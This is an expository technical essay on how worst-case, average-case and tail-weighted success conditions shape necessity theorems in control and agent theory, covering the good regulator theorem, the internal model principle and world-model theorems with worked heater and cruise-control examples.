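# Worst-case and average-case success conditions in theorems about necessary structure

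## What it means to succeed against disturbances

A necessity theorem has the form "if a system succeeds, then it has structure X". Many of these theorems concern regulators, systems such as thermostats and autopilots that act to keep some outcome at or near a target despite disturbances. The good regulator theorem (Conant and Ashby, 1970) states that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. The internal model principle (Francis and Wonham, 1976) is a similar result for linear control systems. Newer theorems concern artificial agents. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. To cover all these cases, "disturbance" here means anything from outside that a system must cope with, whether a signal, a state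 of the world, a task or a change of environment.

Necessity theorems show that a structure is required, whereas more familiar results show that it is useful. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) draws this contrast for control under uncertainty. Classical results show that an optimal controller can use a belief state, a running probability estimate of whatever it cannot observe, but not that it must. A necessity theorem has to rule out every system that succeeds without structure X, so its strength depends on how success is defined. Under a more lenient definition, more systems succeed, and the theorem must show that all of them have X.

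The success condition is the part of a theorem's hypothesis that defines what counts as doing well, and over which cases. Many theorems require success against every disturbance in some class. Machine-learning developers, by contrast, select systems for low average loss on a finite sample, in which rare disturbances hardly appear.

### A heater and a rare frost

Suppose a greenhouse heater must protect a crop each night from either ordinary cold (probability 0.999) or a hard frost (probability 0.001). The loss is 0 if the crop survives and 1 if it dies, whichever disturbance occurs. Ordinary cold requires one burner and a frost requires two, so a heater with only one burner protects the crop on every ordinary night but fails in a frost.

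A toy necessity theorem for this setting would be that any heater that succeeds has a second burner. Whether this is true depends on how we measure loss, and three measures are relevant here. Let r be a regulator, d a disturbance, D the class of disturbances under consideration, P(d) the probability of d, and ℓ(r, d) the loss when r faces d.

Maximum loss: Max(r) = the largest ℓ(r, d) over all d in D

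Expected loss: Mean(r) = Σ P(d) × ℓ(r, d), summed over all d in D

Tail-weighted loss: Tail(r) = the minimum over all numbers v of { v + (1/τ) × Σ P(d) × max(ℓ(r, d) − v, 0) }

A worst-case condition bounds the maximum loss, and an average-case condition bounds the expected loss. The one-burner heater has a maximum loss of 1 and an expected loss of 0.001.

The third measure is the conditional value at risk, which *Statistical Learning with Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) defines as the average of the worst fraction τ of the losses. A condition on this measure is a tail-weighted condition. If τ is 1% and about 100 of 100,000 nights bring a frost, the worst 1% consists of the 100 frosts, with a loss of 1 each, and 900 ordinary nights with no loss. The mean loss over these 1,000 nights is 0.1. The formula, which *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and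 colleagues, 2026) takes from Rockafellar and Uryasev, gives the same answer. For v between 0 and 1, the expression in braces is v + 100 × 0.001 × (1 − v), or 0.1 + 0.9v. This is smallest at v = 0, where it equals 0.1, and the expression is larger than 0.1 for any v outside that range.

A shorter definition, also in use, gives the wrong value for this example. It takes the mean of all losses at or above the value at risk, which is the lowest level that at most a fraction τ of cases exceed. Frosts occur on only 0.1% of nights, so at τ = 1% the value at risk is 0. Every night has a loss of at least 0, so the shorter definition averages over all nights and gives 0.001. The minimum formula is correct even when losses jump from 0 to 1; as *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) points out, it needs no continuity assumption.

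The tail-weighted loss can also be read as an average that gives rare cases extra weight. Löhr and colleagues write it as the highest expected loss that reweighting the disturbances can produce when no probability may grow by more than a factor of 1/τ. At τ = 1%, the frost's probability can rise from 0.001 to 0.1, which raises the heater's expected loss. At τ = 100%, no probability can grow, so the measure is the ordinary expected loss. At τ = 0.1%, the frost's probability can rise to 1, and the loss reaches 1. *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler, 2016) similarly expresses the maximum loss over a set of training examples as the highest weighted average when the weights can be chosen freely.

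As τ shrinks, the tail-weighted loss approaches the essential supremum, which is the maximum loss when cases of probability zero are ignored. This can be lower than the worst-case loss, because a worst-case condition can include a disturbance that has probability zero under P, and multiplying that probability by any factor leaves it at zero.

### The cases a condition covers

The heater's loss depends only on the weather. In actual theorems, the loss can depend on the disturbance, the system's starting state, its physical parameters, its goal and random noise. For each of these, a theorem can either require success for every value or average over the values, and it need not treat them all the same way.

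Suppose the burners light on only 98% of nights. A two-burner heater then has an expected loss of 0.02 on ordinary nights and 0.02 on frosty ones. It meets the condition "for every kind of weather, expected loss at most 0.02", which averages over ignition within each kind of weather and then takes the worst case over weather. It fails any condition that requires zero loss on every night.

The LessWrong post *seven ways to improve the internal model principle* observes that an abstract version of the principle assumes the system is already in a set of "good" states and stays there. This version doesn't cover how the system got there or what it would do if pushed out of the set. It also treats the regulator and environment as deterministic, whereas the good regulator theorem treats the environment as a random variable, with each value independent of the last.

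When a theorem covers "every" value of a physical parameter, it covers only the range an engineer has chosen. In robust control, the branch of engineering that designs for uncertain parameters, a controller traditionally has to work at every value in a chosen set. Chen, Aravena and Zhou (2007) show in *Risk Analysis in Robust Control* that such a set can leave out possible values. Their simplest example is a draining tank. In the usual linear approximation, the coefficient that describes the outflow varies with one over the square root of the liquid's height, so it can take any positive value, and no bounded range covers every height. They also prove that, for a broad class of linear systems, a controller that is stable across a finite range of parameters always fails at some value outside it. They argue instead for a guarantee that covers most values in the set, with an accepted risk for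 the rest.

Goals and noise come together in the theorem of Richens and colleagues. Their agent faces goals built from sequences of sub-goals, and the theorem requires, for every goal with at most n sub-goals in sequence:

P(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent achieves it)

Here δ is the tolerated failure rate. If the best possible agent would achieve some goal with probability 0.8 and δ is 0.1, the agent must achieve it with probability at least 0.72. The condition must hold for every goal, but each probability is an average over the environment's random responses to actions. Nayebi averages over the goals as well. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024) concerns interventions, which are deliberate changes to the process that generates the agent's data, whereas the goals of the 2025 theorem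 all belong to one fixed environment.

Success conditions for agents often use regret, the shortfall from the best achievable performance on the same task. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) studies repeated choices among options whose payoffs drift. For each way the environment could unfold, it averages regret over the random rewards, then either averages the results across environments or takes their maximum. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent that is optimal on average over unknown environments requires a known prior, a probability distribution over those environments, while one that minimises its maximum regret does not.

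Averages can appear in a theorem's conclusion too. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) derives a requirement on the information that passes from challenge to response through a regulator. The theorem's quantities are averages over background contexts, so the paper describes the result as an aggregate statement that guarantees nothing about individual contexts.

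### Exact and approximate success

The heater needs the second burner if its expected loss must be exactly zero. Frost has positive probability, so failing in frost raises the expected loss above zero, even if only to 0.001. The heater also needs the second burner if its maximum loss must be zero. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler make the same point about a finite training set. When some solution has zero loss on every example, minimising the average loss and minimising the maximum loss give the same solutions.

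Worst-case and average-case conditions differ once a little loss is allowed. If each loss is 0 or 1, a maximum below 1 means that there are no mistakes, while an average below 1 means only that at least one case came out right. On a training set of m equally weighted examples, the average must be below 1/m to guarantee that there are no mistakes. In the greenhouse example, a grower can buy the one-burner heater if the limit on expected loss is 0.001, but not if it is 0.0009. More generally, an otherwise perfect system can leave a disturbance with probability p and loss c unhandled whenever the limit on expected loss is at least p × c.

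When no policy can achieve zero loss, exact success means achieving the lowest possible loss. For example, a grower might have to set the heat at dusk, before knowing the weather. The high setting saves the crop in a frost but ruins it on an ordinary night, and the low setting does the reverse. If a ruined crop counts as a loss of 1 and frost comes one night in a thousand, the low setting has the lowest expected loss, 0.001. If the grower may choose at random, and the loss for each kind of night is averaged over that choice, the lowest worst-case loss is one half, achieved by choosing high or low with equal probability. The two criteria therefore pick different policies. If frost came on half of all nights, every policy would have an expected loss of one half, so the random choice would be optimal under both criteria. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* uses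 von Neumann's minimax theorem to prove a general version for regret. For a finite set of environments, the best achievable worst-case regret equals the best achievable average regret under the least favourable prior.

Some necessity theorems have an exact and an approximate form, with different conclusions. Richens and Everitt proved both forms of their theorem, as the Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains. When regret is zero under every allowed intervention, the agent's choices determine the whole graph of causes of its utility and the associated probabilities. When regret is small but not zero, they determine only part of the graph, and the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to the regret. Both results hold for almost all environments that meet the theorems' assumptions. The approximate case is familiar in engineering, where the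 error in many control systems becomes small but never vanishes. *Seven ways to improve the internal model principle* calls zero error an idealisation that holds only in the limit of infinite time.

### Training and selection

In the standard account of machine learning, the training examples are independent draws from one fixed probability distribution. The aim is a low expected loss under that distribution, but the learner does not know it and so minimises the average loss over the examples it has. Neural networks usually do this by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a few random examples and shifts the network's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on them. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler explain that this suits the average loss because the gradient on a randomly chosen example equals, on average, the gradient of the average loss. The gradient of the maximum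 loss cannot be estimated this way. Minimising the maximum is also fragile, since a single corrupted example can make the result meaningless. Under independent sampling, a disturbance appears about as often as its probability implies. If frost occurs on one night in 1,000 on average, some records of 1,000 nights will contain no frost.

Training, natural selection and competition for profit all select systems by performance. John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2021) proposed a research programme about such processes in the post *Selection Theorems*. A selection theorem describes what kind of agent such a process will favour across a broad class of environments: which components the agent has, what passes between them, and how they relate to the underlying physical system. The theorem need not mention selection and may just describe an optimum. Wentworth counts the good regulator theorem and the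 coherence theorems as examples. By the coherence theorems, any strategy that no other strategy dominates is equivalent to maximising expected utility.

Knowing what is optimal isn't enough to predict what selection will produce without extra assumptions. In the follow-up post *some existing selection theorems*, Wentworth expects selection to weed out a dominated strategy if the available strategies are varied enough, the process can find the better one, and the theorem's assumptions fit the process.

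A problem statement can accidentally omit part of the success condition. In another post, *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), Wentworth asks whether a system that steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states must contain a world model and a search process. Thane Ruthenis suggested in the comments that the premise should say "robustly steers". His test was a thermostat that can hold a room's temperature while a hostile civilisation tries to cool it. Wentworth replied that he had always intended robustness to be part of the problem, but didn't notice he had left it out until after he finished the post.

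## The internal model principle: which disturbances a perfect regulator must reproduce

A car's cruise control needs more throttle on a long, steady uphill slope than on the flat. If the controller adds throttle in proportion to the speed error, the car settles slightly below the set speed, because zero error would mean zero extra throttle. To remove the error completely, the controller must supply extra throttle even when the error is zero. An integrator can do this because it adds up the error over time, and once the error is zero, the total can stay constant at whatever value the slope requires. The integrator is therefore an internal model of constant disturbances.

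The internal model principle generalises this example. In *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, Francis and Wonham (1975) considered linear regulators that still remove the error after small changes in the system's parameters. They proved that such a regulator needs feedback from the regulated variable and, inside the feedback loop, a suitably duplicated model of the dynamics of the disturbance and reference signals. Weakening "every disturbance" to "almost every disturbance" has little effect on the linear theorem's conclusion, but if a small error is allowed, the conclusion no longer follows.

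### The regulator equations

The linear theorem describes an exosystem, which generates the disturbance and reference signals, a plant, which is the thing to be regulated, and a controller. In the notation of the textbook chapter *Output regulation and internal model principle*:

Exosystem: ẇ = Sw

Plant: ẋ = Ax + Bu + Pw

Error: e = Cx − Qw

Controller: ż = Fz + Ge, with u = Hz

Here w, x and z are the states of the exosystem, plant and controller, u is the control input, a dot means rate of change, and the capital letters are constant matrices. The exosystem need not be a physical object. Wonham called it a "convenient fiction" (quoted in Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025, *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*).

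The success condition has two parts. When w is zero, the plant and controller must return to rest from any starting point. When w is present, e must tend to zero for every initial state of the plant, the controller and the system that generates w.

In a stable loop, the early transients die out and the plant and control input then follow the exosystem, with x = Πw and u = Γw for some matrices Π and Γ. Substituting these into the plant's equation and setting the error to zero gives the regulator equations:

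ΠS = AΠ + P + BΓ

0 = CΠ − Q

If the first equation holds, the plant can move in step with the exosystem, and if the second also holds, the error is zero while it does. The chapter proves that, for an exosystem without decaying modes and a plant that feedback can stabilise, a controller that observes x and w can succeed if and only if these equations have a solution. The same holds for a controller that receives only e, provided that e carries enough information about x and w. The equations may have no solution if the plant has a zero at one of the exosystem's modes, meaning that it blocks that mode between control input and output.

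The controller's only input is e, which is zero in the steady state, so the controller then runs on its own according to ż = Fz. It must still produce u = Γw. Writing its state as z = Σw gives ΣS = FΣ and HΣ = Γ. Every mode of the required control must therefore be a mode of F, which is why the controller needs an internal model.

For particular parameter values, Γ may be zero on some mode, and the controller then doesn't need to reproduce that mode. Requiring robustness rules out these coincidences. Suppose a small extra disturbance Dw enters through the same channel as the control, so that P becomes P + BD. The matrices Π and Γ − D now solve the regulator equations, because the control has to cancel the extra disturbance.

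Suppose the plant has p regulated outputs, p control inputs and no zeros at the exosystem's modes, so the solution is unique. Let v be an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue λ. The required control along v is (Γ − D)v, and small changes in D can shift it in p independent directions. F and H stay fixed as D changes, and FΣv = ΣSv = λΣv, so each required value must equal H times an eigenvector of F with eigenvalue λ. To produce p independent values, F must have p independent eigenvectors with that eigenvalue, so the controller must contain a copy of the mode for each regulated output.

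*Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (Laakkonen, 2017) uses a very broad robustness condition, in which the controller must regulate every plant it stabilises. Under this condition, every element of the controller must contain the unstable dynamics of each element of the signal generator.

### Which modes the theorem forces

The theorem forces a mode only if it persists, reaches the error and actually occurs.

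Disturbance modes that decay vanish on their own, so a regulator need not reproduce them. *Adaptation Implies Internal Model* (Sontag, 2002) uses this fact in a proof for linear systems. The response from disturbance to output is a ratio of polynomials p(s)/q(s), and the exosystem contributes a factor 1/π(s), whose poles correspond to its modes. For the output to vanish, the product must have only poles whose modes decay, so p must contain a factor that cancels every other pole of 1/π. Dividing q by p then shows that the system is equivalent to one with a feedback part whose denominator is p, so the cancelled poles reappear in that part as the internal model.

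A persistent disturbance may also have no effect on the error. Laakkonen's proof that the internal model is necessary uses only reference signals, which enter the error directly. Laakkonen notes that the internal model condition may be stronger than necessary if the only persistent signals are disturbances.

An example from the textbook chapter shows why a mode must also occur. The plant is a second-order system, such as a mass on a spring, with position x₁ and velocity x₂:

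ẋ₁ = x₂

ẋ₂ = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + bu + dw₁

The disturbance w₁ is constant but unknown. The position has to follow a sinusoid w₂ with a fixed frequency ω and any amplitude and phase, generated by ẇ₂ = ωw₃ and ẇ₃ = −ωw₂. The exosystem's eigenvalues are 0, iω and −iω. Zero error means that x₁ = w₂, so x₂ = ωw₃, and the plant's equation then gives the required control:

u = −(1/b) × [dw₁ + (a₁ + ω²)w₂ + a₂ωw₃]

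With no input, the controller must generate a constant plus a sinusoid. It therefore needs an integrator, which has a pole at 0, and an undamped oscillator, which has poles at ±iω.

If the sinusoid's amplitude is always zero, then w₂ and w₃ are zero and the control reduces to −dw₁/b. An integrator can supply this, so the regulator needs no oscillator. The oscillator is necessary only because the success condition covers exosystem states with non-zero amplitude. An oscillator at ω also does not remove the error from a sinusoid at another frequency.

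The same formula shows that perfect tracking need not be robust. If a₁ = −ω² and a₂ = 0, the plant itself oscillates at frequency ω, and the required control has no sinusoidal part. A controller with only an integrator can then track the sinusoid perfectly if it stabilises the loop, but it loses perfect tracking after any small change in a₁.

### From every disturbance to almost every disturbance

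The linear success condition covers every initial state of the exosystem, but success on a few states that span the state space guarantees success on all of them. Let Π now describe the steady response of any stable loop, whether or not it regulates perfectly. After the transients die out, the error is Rw, where R = CΠ − Q. If the error vanishes for two exosystem states, it also vanishes for their sum and for any multiple of either, because the loop is linear. The states with zero error therefore form a linear subspace. If that subspace contains a spanning set, it is the whole state space.

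If the exosystem's initial state is random and the eventual error must be zero with probability one, then all of the probability must lie in the subspace of successes. If no proper subspace contains all of the probability, the subspace of successes must be the whole space. The controller then succeeds on every disturbance, including any that had probability zero, and the full conclusion of the theorem follows.

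If the distribution has a density, the argument needs only a positive probability of zero eventual error, rather than probability one. Every smaller subspace then has probability zero, so a controller that achieves zero eventual error on 1% of draws achieves it on all of them. A single run can also be enough, because each later state of the exosystem could equally have been its starting state. In the example above, a run with a non-zero constant and a non-zero sinusoid passes through states that span all three dimensions. Zero eventual error on that run therefore implies zero eventual error for every constant and for every amplitude and phase at frequency ω.

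A similar argument applies to the plant's parameters. For a fixed controller, the entries of R are ratios of polynomials in the parameters and are well defined wherever the loop is stable. If a polynomial is zero with positive probability under a distribution that has a density, it is zero everywhere. So a controller that has zero error for a positive fraction of randomly perturbed plants has zero error for every plant in the family that it stabilises. Coincidences such as a₁ = −ω² and a₂ = 0 have probability zero.

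This argument does not apply to a mode that never appears in the draws. If every draw has a sinusoid of amplitude zero, the draws lie in a smaller subspace and the oscillator is unnecessary.

Random frequencies cause a different problem, because each frequency belongs to a different exosystem. The fraction of a sinusoid that remains in the error is a ratio of polynomials in the frequency. A physical feedback loop cannot make this ratio zero everywhere, so it is zero at only finitely many frequencies. If the frequency is drawn from a continuous range, a linear controller with finitely many state variables has probability zero of exact success, so the theorem's condition is never met.

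The argument also fails in nonlinear systems. For example, a motor with limited torque may cancel a small constant load perfectly but fail to cancel a large one. No finite experiment can confirm that an error tends to exactly zero.

### What a small error leaves open

The plant ẋ = −x + u + w has a constant disturbance w and a target of x = 0. With the controller u = −99x, which has no internal state, x settles at w/100. A second controller uses a leaky integrator, ż = −0.01z + x with u = −0.99z. Its pole at −0.01 is close to a pure integrator's pole at 0, so it contains a near-copy of the exosystem, but x still settles at w/100.

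A worst-case condition doesn't distinguish the two controllers either. If w never exceeds 1 in absolute value, both keep the largest steady-state error at 0.01. The integrator is necessary in this example because the error must be exactly zero, whether the condition uses a maximum or an average. In the greenhouse heater example, by contrast, requiring a maximum loss below 1 was enough to make the second burner necessary.

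Keeping the error small, without eliminating it, requires high loop gain rather than an internal model. In a loop with one input and one output, let L be the loop gain at some frequency, the factor by which a sinusoid changes on one trip around the loop. The fraction of a reference sinusoid that remains as error is 1/|1 + L|. To keep this at or below δ, |L| must be at least 1/δ − 1, which is 99 for a 1% error. The necessary gain grows without limit as δ approaches zero, and zero error requires the loop to have a pole at that frequency. Wonham (2018) writes in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* that feedback alone reduces the error only through high loop gain, while feedback with an internal model removes it with moderate average gain.

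With an average-case condition, the necessary gain also depends on how often a mode occurs. Suppose a reference sinusoid of amplitude 1 appears in one run in 1,000, and the other runs have no error. If the controller does not track the sinusoid at all, the mean squared error in that run is 0.5, which adds 0.0005 to the average. If the limit is 0.0005, the controller needs no gain at that frequency. If the limit is 0.000005, the error amplitude must shrink by a factor of ten, so the loop gain must be at least 9. The controller must contain an exact copy of the mode only if the limit is zero. The average quadratic cost used in optimal control is also an approximate condition.

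### Periodic signals with infinitely many modes

A signal that repeats every T seconds can contain a constant and sinusoids at every multiple of the frequency 1/T. To remove the error for all such signals, a controller needs infinitely many modes. Repetitive control produces these modes using a delay line, which stores one period of the signal and feeds it back. The loop's transfer function, 1/(1 − e^(−sT)), has a pole at s = 2πik/T for every integer k. Laakkonen credits Yamamoto and Hara (1988) with a formulation of the internal model principle for a class of infinite-dimensional systems.

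A controller with finitely many oscillators can remove only the corresponding harmonics. For a square wave that alternates between 1 and −1, the first, third and fifth harmonics carry about 81.1%, 9.0% and 3.2% of the power, so a controller with these three modes removes about 93.3% of it. If the loop leaves the other harmonics unchanged, the mean squared error is about 0.067, and adding more oscillators brings it as close to zero as desired. But the peak error stays at about 1 or more no matter how many oscillators are added, because just after each jump any finite sum of harmonics is still near zero while the square wave is already at 1 or −1.

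Harmonics also limit what regulators can do in nonlinear systems. *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model* (Bin, Astolfi and Marconi, 2020) distinguishes three goals. Asymptotic regulation means that the error tends to zero. Approximate regulation means that it eventually stays within some bound ε. Practical regulation means that the engineer can make ε as small as desired by tuning the controller.

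Bin and colleagues motivate their result with a plant whose disturbance is a function q of a sinusoid. The standard internal model works if q stays linear when perturbed, but if q can change into any nearby continuous function, the disturbance can gain energy at many multiples of the original frequency. They prove that, for some problems, no regulator with smooth equations and finitely many state variables can robustly achieve zero error under such perturbations. They conclude that approximate regulation is the right goal for uncertain nonlinear systems when robustness matters.

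They also propose removing chosen harmonics from the error, such as the dominant one, as a goal between zero error and a simple bound. An internal oscillator driven by the error can do this even in a nonlinear loop. If a periodic error contained the oscillator's own frequency, the oscillator would resonate and its state would grow without limit. So when the loop settles into a bounded periodic motion of the same period, the error cannot contain that frequency. By the same reasoning, with an integrator the error averages to zero over time, though it may be large at any given moment.

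### Sontag's nonlinear theorem

Sontag's main theorem applies to nonlinear systems and requires neither robustness nor a division into plant and controller. A system with state x, input u and output y "adapts" to a class of inputs if, for each input in the class and each initial state, x stays bounded and y tends to zero. The theorem needs an extra assumption, because a system whose output is always zero adapts to everything without containing a model of anything. Sontag assumes that sudden changes in the input show up in the output. More precisely, some derivative of y depends directly on u, with a coefficient that is never zero, and no lower derivative depends directly on u. The theorem also requires two technical assumptions that linear systems satisfy automatically.

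The inputs must come from an exosystem whose trajectories keep returning close to their starting points, which rules out disturbances that die away. Under these conditions, a change of coordinates splits the system into two parts. One of them receives only y from outside and can generate every input in the class when y is zero.

The proof first shows that, for each input u, the system has a motion along which y is zero at all times, so all derivatives of y are zero too. The first derivative that contains u has the form b + au, where a and b depend on the system's state and a is never zero. Setting this derivative to zero gives u = −b/a, so the state of the internal part determines the input along this motion.

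The internal model a system must contain depends on the class of inputs to which it adapts. If the class consists of all constants, the system must contain a part that can generate every constant. If the class also includes sinusoids, that part must generate them too. If the class contains only the zero input, the part need only generate zero. The proof handles one input at a time, so a system that adapts to almost every input must be able to reproduce almost every input. In the linear theorem, superposition extends success to the remaining cases. Nonlinear systems lack superposition, so they may contain no counterpart of an input on which they fail.

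### Wonham's version for sets and functions

Wonham's 2018 note gives a version that uses no differential equations at all. The exosystem, controller and plant together have a finite set of possible states, and a function gives the next state from the current one. The first theorem in the note has four assumptions:

- Internal stability: from every initial state, the whole system eventually enters an attractor and stays there. The attractor contains one state of the whole system for each exosystem state.
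- Perfect regulation: every state in the attractor belongs to a target set, where the error is zero.
- Error feedback: at every state in the target set, the controller's next state depends only on its current state.
- Detectability: any two different states in the attractor lead to different sequences of controller states.

The conclusion is that each exosystem state has its own controller state, and the controller steps through these states exactly as the exosystem steps through its own. If two different attractor states had the same controller state, then by error feedback their next controller states would also be the same, and so would all later ones, which detectability rules out.

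A second theorem derives error feedback from robustness. The other three assumptions must now hold for every value of a set of parameters. Wonham adds a "crucial" assumption, rich parameter perturbation: for each fixed exosystem state, varying the parameters moves the actual exosystem state through all its possible values, and the same holds for the plant state. The controller's next state doesn't change with the exosystem's or the plant's parameters, so it cannot depend on the exosystem or plant states either, which is the error feedback condition.

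Because the set of states is finite, success with probability one is the same as success from every state if each state has positive probability. The spanning argument has no equivalent here, since success from one starting state shows only what happens along the path from that state. If the exosystem has two separate cycles, success on one does not show whether the controller succeeds on the other.

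Baltieri and colleagues question the assumption that each exosystem state corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system, which they consider strong and hard to motivate. They show that without this assumption the controller still has a model, but of the whole attracting system, including the plant and the controller itself. Their definition of a model also allows the controller to merge many states into one, so a controller that settles into a single state counts as a very crude model. In Wonham's theorem, detectability rules out such a controller unless the exosystem also has a single state.

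### Noise, good states and a rock on a beach

The set version's determinism matters because a controller that runs on its own cannot stay matched to an environment that changes at random. Baltieri and colleagues give a common case in which error feedback fails. If the target set allows a margin of error and there is noise, the controller must keep reacting to the noise to stay within the margin, so it is not autonomous even when regulation succeeds. They also show that a model in Wonham's sense is a special case of Bayesian filtering, in which the filter tracks which states are possible but not how probable they are, and observations never change its conclusions.

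Noise affects the linear theorem less. If zero-mean noise enters a stable linear loop, the expected values of the states obey the noise-free equations. A regulator whose expected error vanishes robustly for every exosystem state must therefore contain the same internal model. Vanishing expected error is a weaker condition than vanishing expected loss, because positive and negative errors can cancel.

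Wonham's 2018 version loosens the restriction to "good" states by requiring the system to reach the attractor from every initial state, but it doesn't establish what structure gets the system there. The linear theorem's conclusion about structure also applies in bad states, because the matrix F is the same there as in good states, and the error drives the internal model whenever regulation is imperfect.

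In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani (2024) argues that the conclusion of Wonham's theorem is too weak to show that a system has a model in any useful sense. One of his examples is a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock up the beach, out of reach of later waves. If the first wave is low, it drags the rock to the seabed. The rock also contains a clock, such as a pattern of radioactive emission. Its location and the time together determine the height of every later wave. Once the rock's states are grouped by the wave height that accompanies them, the groups alternate as the waves do. The rock therefore meets the formal criteria for an internal model even though it regulates nothing.

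Thobani's other example is a bicycle's suspension spring, whose length mirrors the height of the terrain. One could exclude the spring by requiring that the environment have no causal influence on the controller during perfect regulation. He replies that the rock would still qualify, because no wave after the first affects it. In his view, a real model must make predictions that an agent can use to guide its behaviour. He adds that nobody could use the rock to predict the waves without an independent way to identify the groups of states, which might take an infinitely long list. This point is weaker for the rock example, where it is enough to know the rock's location and whether the hour is odd or even, than for environments with no simple pattern.

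The rock shows that the set version's definition of a model is permissive, but it is not a counterexample to the linear theorem, which requires the copy to be inside a feedback loop and respond to errors. The integrator in a car's cruise control would settle at a new value if the slope changed, whereas the rock would stay out of step with the waves if their timing shifted.

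## The good regulator theorem: success measured by entropy

The good regulator theorem's success condition depends on a probability distribution, unlike that of the internal model principle. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) counts a regulator as successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, given how often each system state occurs. A regulator that meets this condition exactly must act consistently in every state with positive probability, but one that only comes close can mishandle rare states, because doing so makes the outcome only slightly less predictable.

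### The theorem and its proof

The theorem has three random variables. S is the state of the system, including whatever disturbs it, and has a fixed distribution p(S). R is the regulator's action, which may be random and follows the conditional probabilities p(R|S), so the regulator can respond to the exact state. Z is the outcome, which the other two determine through a function, Z = ψ(R, S). An optimal regulator minimises the entropy of the outcome:

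H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), summed over all outcomes z

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is 0 bits if the same outcome always occurs and 1 bit if only two outcomes are possible and they are equally likely.

The main step of the proof is a lemma: an optimal regulator never produces two different outcomes from the same state. Suppose that in state s a regulator sometimes takes action r₁, which leads to z₁, and sometimes r₂, which leads to z₂. Let z₁ be the outcome that is more probable overall, or either one if they tie. Now make the regulator choose r₁ slightly more often in state s, so that a small probability Δ moves from z₂ to z₁. As Δ grows, the entropy changes at the rate

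log₂ [(p(z₂) − Δ) / (p(z₁) + Δ)]

This is negative because the numerator is smaller than the denominator. The entropy therefore falls, so the original regulator was not optimal. This happens because entropy is concave. A mixture of two different distributions has more entropy than the weighted average of their entropies, so at least one of the two has less entropy than the mixture.

*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2024) gives an example with three equally likely states. In one state the regulator tosses a coin to choose between two actions with different outcomes, and in the other two it always produces the first of these outcomes. The first outcome has probability 5/6 and the second has 1/6, so the entropy is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always produces the first outcome in all three states, the entropy falls to zero.

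Several actions may still lead to the same outcome in a given state, and an optimal regulator could choose among them at random. Conant and Ashby regard this as unnecessary complexity. Fixing one action for each state leaves H(Z) unchanged and makes the action a function of the state, R = h(S). Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator has this form.

Conant and Ashby state the lemma for every state, but it holds only for states with positive probability. The proof moves probability between outcomes within one state, and a state of probability zero has none to move. Simplicity still requires a single action in each zero-probability state, but it can be any action.

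### Is the function a model?

Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model because the mapping h takes the system's states to the regulator's actions. They acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models in this sense, but all of these are unnecessarily complex.

However, the mapping can be trivial. Suppose extra heat never harms the greenhouse crop. A heater with no sensor that lights both burners every night then keeps the crop alive in all weather. The outcome has zero entropy, and the heater's action is a constant function of the weather. Harwood doesn't think it sensible to call such a regulator a model, and considers the theorem a result about random variables and entropy instead.

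At the other extreme, the regulator could copy the state. Wentworth (2021) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that this also counts as a model under the theorem, even if the system is complex. The regulator has nothing to reconstruct, because the proof assumes it observes the state directly. Wentworth concludes that Conant and Ashby's claim is false if making a model means working out a system's variables or structure from partial information.

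The theorem's relevance to everyday regulators is also in dispute. In the comments on Harwood's post, Richard Kennaway objected that a room thermostat senses the room's temperature, which is the outcome, and not the weather that disturbs it. Conant and Ashby say that the theorem covers such "error-controlled" regulators too. But they consider them inferior, because the outcome must go wrong before the regulator can respond, so the outcome's entropy cannot reach zero. Their example of the better kind is a cow in a stream of ice-cold air, whose skin senses the cold and whose blood temperature rises without first falling. The linear internal model principle, by contrast, concerns regulators that respond to the error, and its success condition ignores the early transients. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) dismisses the good regulator theorem as not immediately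 useful for neural networks, partly because its premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

### Three criteria for success

Conant and Ashby describe two other criteria before choosing entropy. The first is a worst-case condition, which requires the outcome to fall in a set of good outcomes for every value of the disturbance, as when a hunter must hit a pheasant whatever the wind and the angle of flight. The second is an average-case condition, which requires outcomes on a numerical scale to have a small root-mean-square and so gives extra weight to large errors. Entropy is also an average, the expected value of log₂(1/p(z)). Conant and Ashby chose it because it needs no numerical scale, so it applies even when one can only classify outcomes, such as the species of fish in a trawl.

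They add that the criteria tend to agree, since a perfectly constant outcome has zero entropy and zero root-mean-square, although a mathematician could devise cases where they disagree. The criteria agree on constant outcomes if one measures deviations from the average outcome. If one measures deviations from a target, the criteria already disagree in the greenhouse example. Suppose the crop dies every night without heat.

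| Heater | Crop survives in all weather? | Root-mean-square loss | Entropy of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two burners | Yes | 0 | 0 bits |
| One burner | No | 0.032 | 0.0114 bits |
| No burners | No | 1 | 0 bits |

Under the entropy criterion, a heater with no burners is optimal, and better than one that saves the crop on 999 nights in 1,000. So the toy theorem that any successful heater has a second burner is false under this criterion, even for exact success. Harwood repeats a similar example from Daniel Scholten, a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F, and suggests treating low entropy as necessary or desirable in a regulator but not sufficient.

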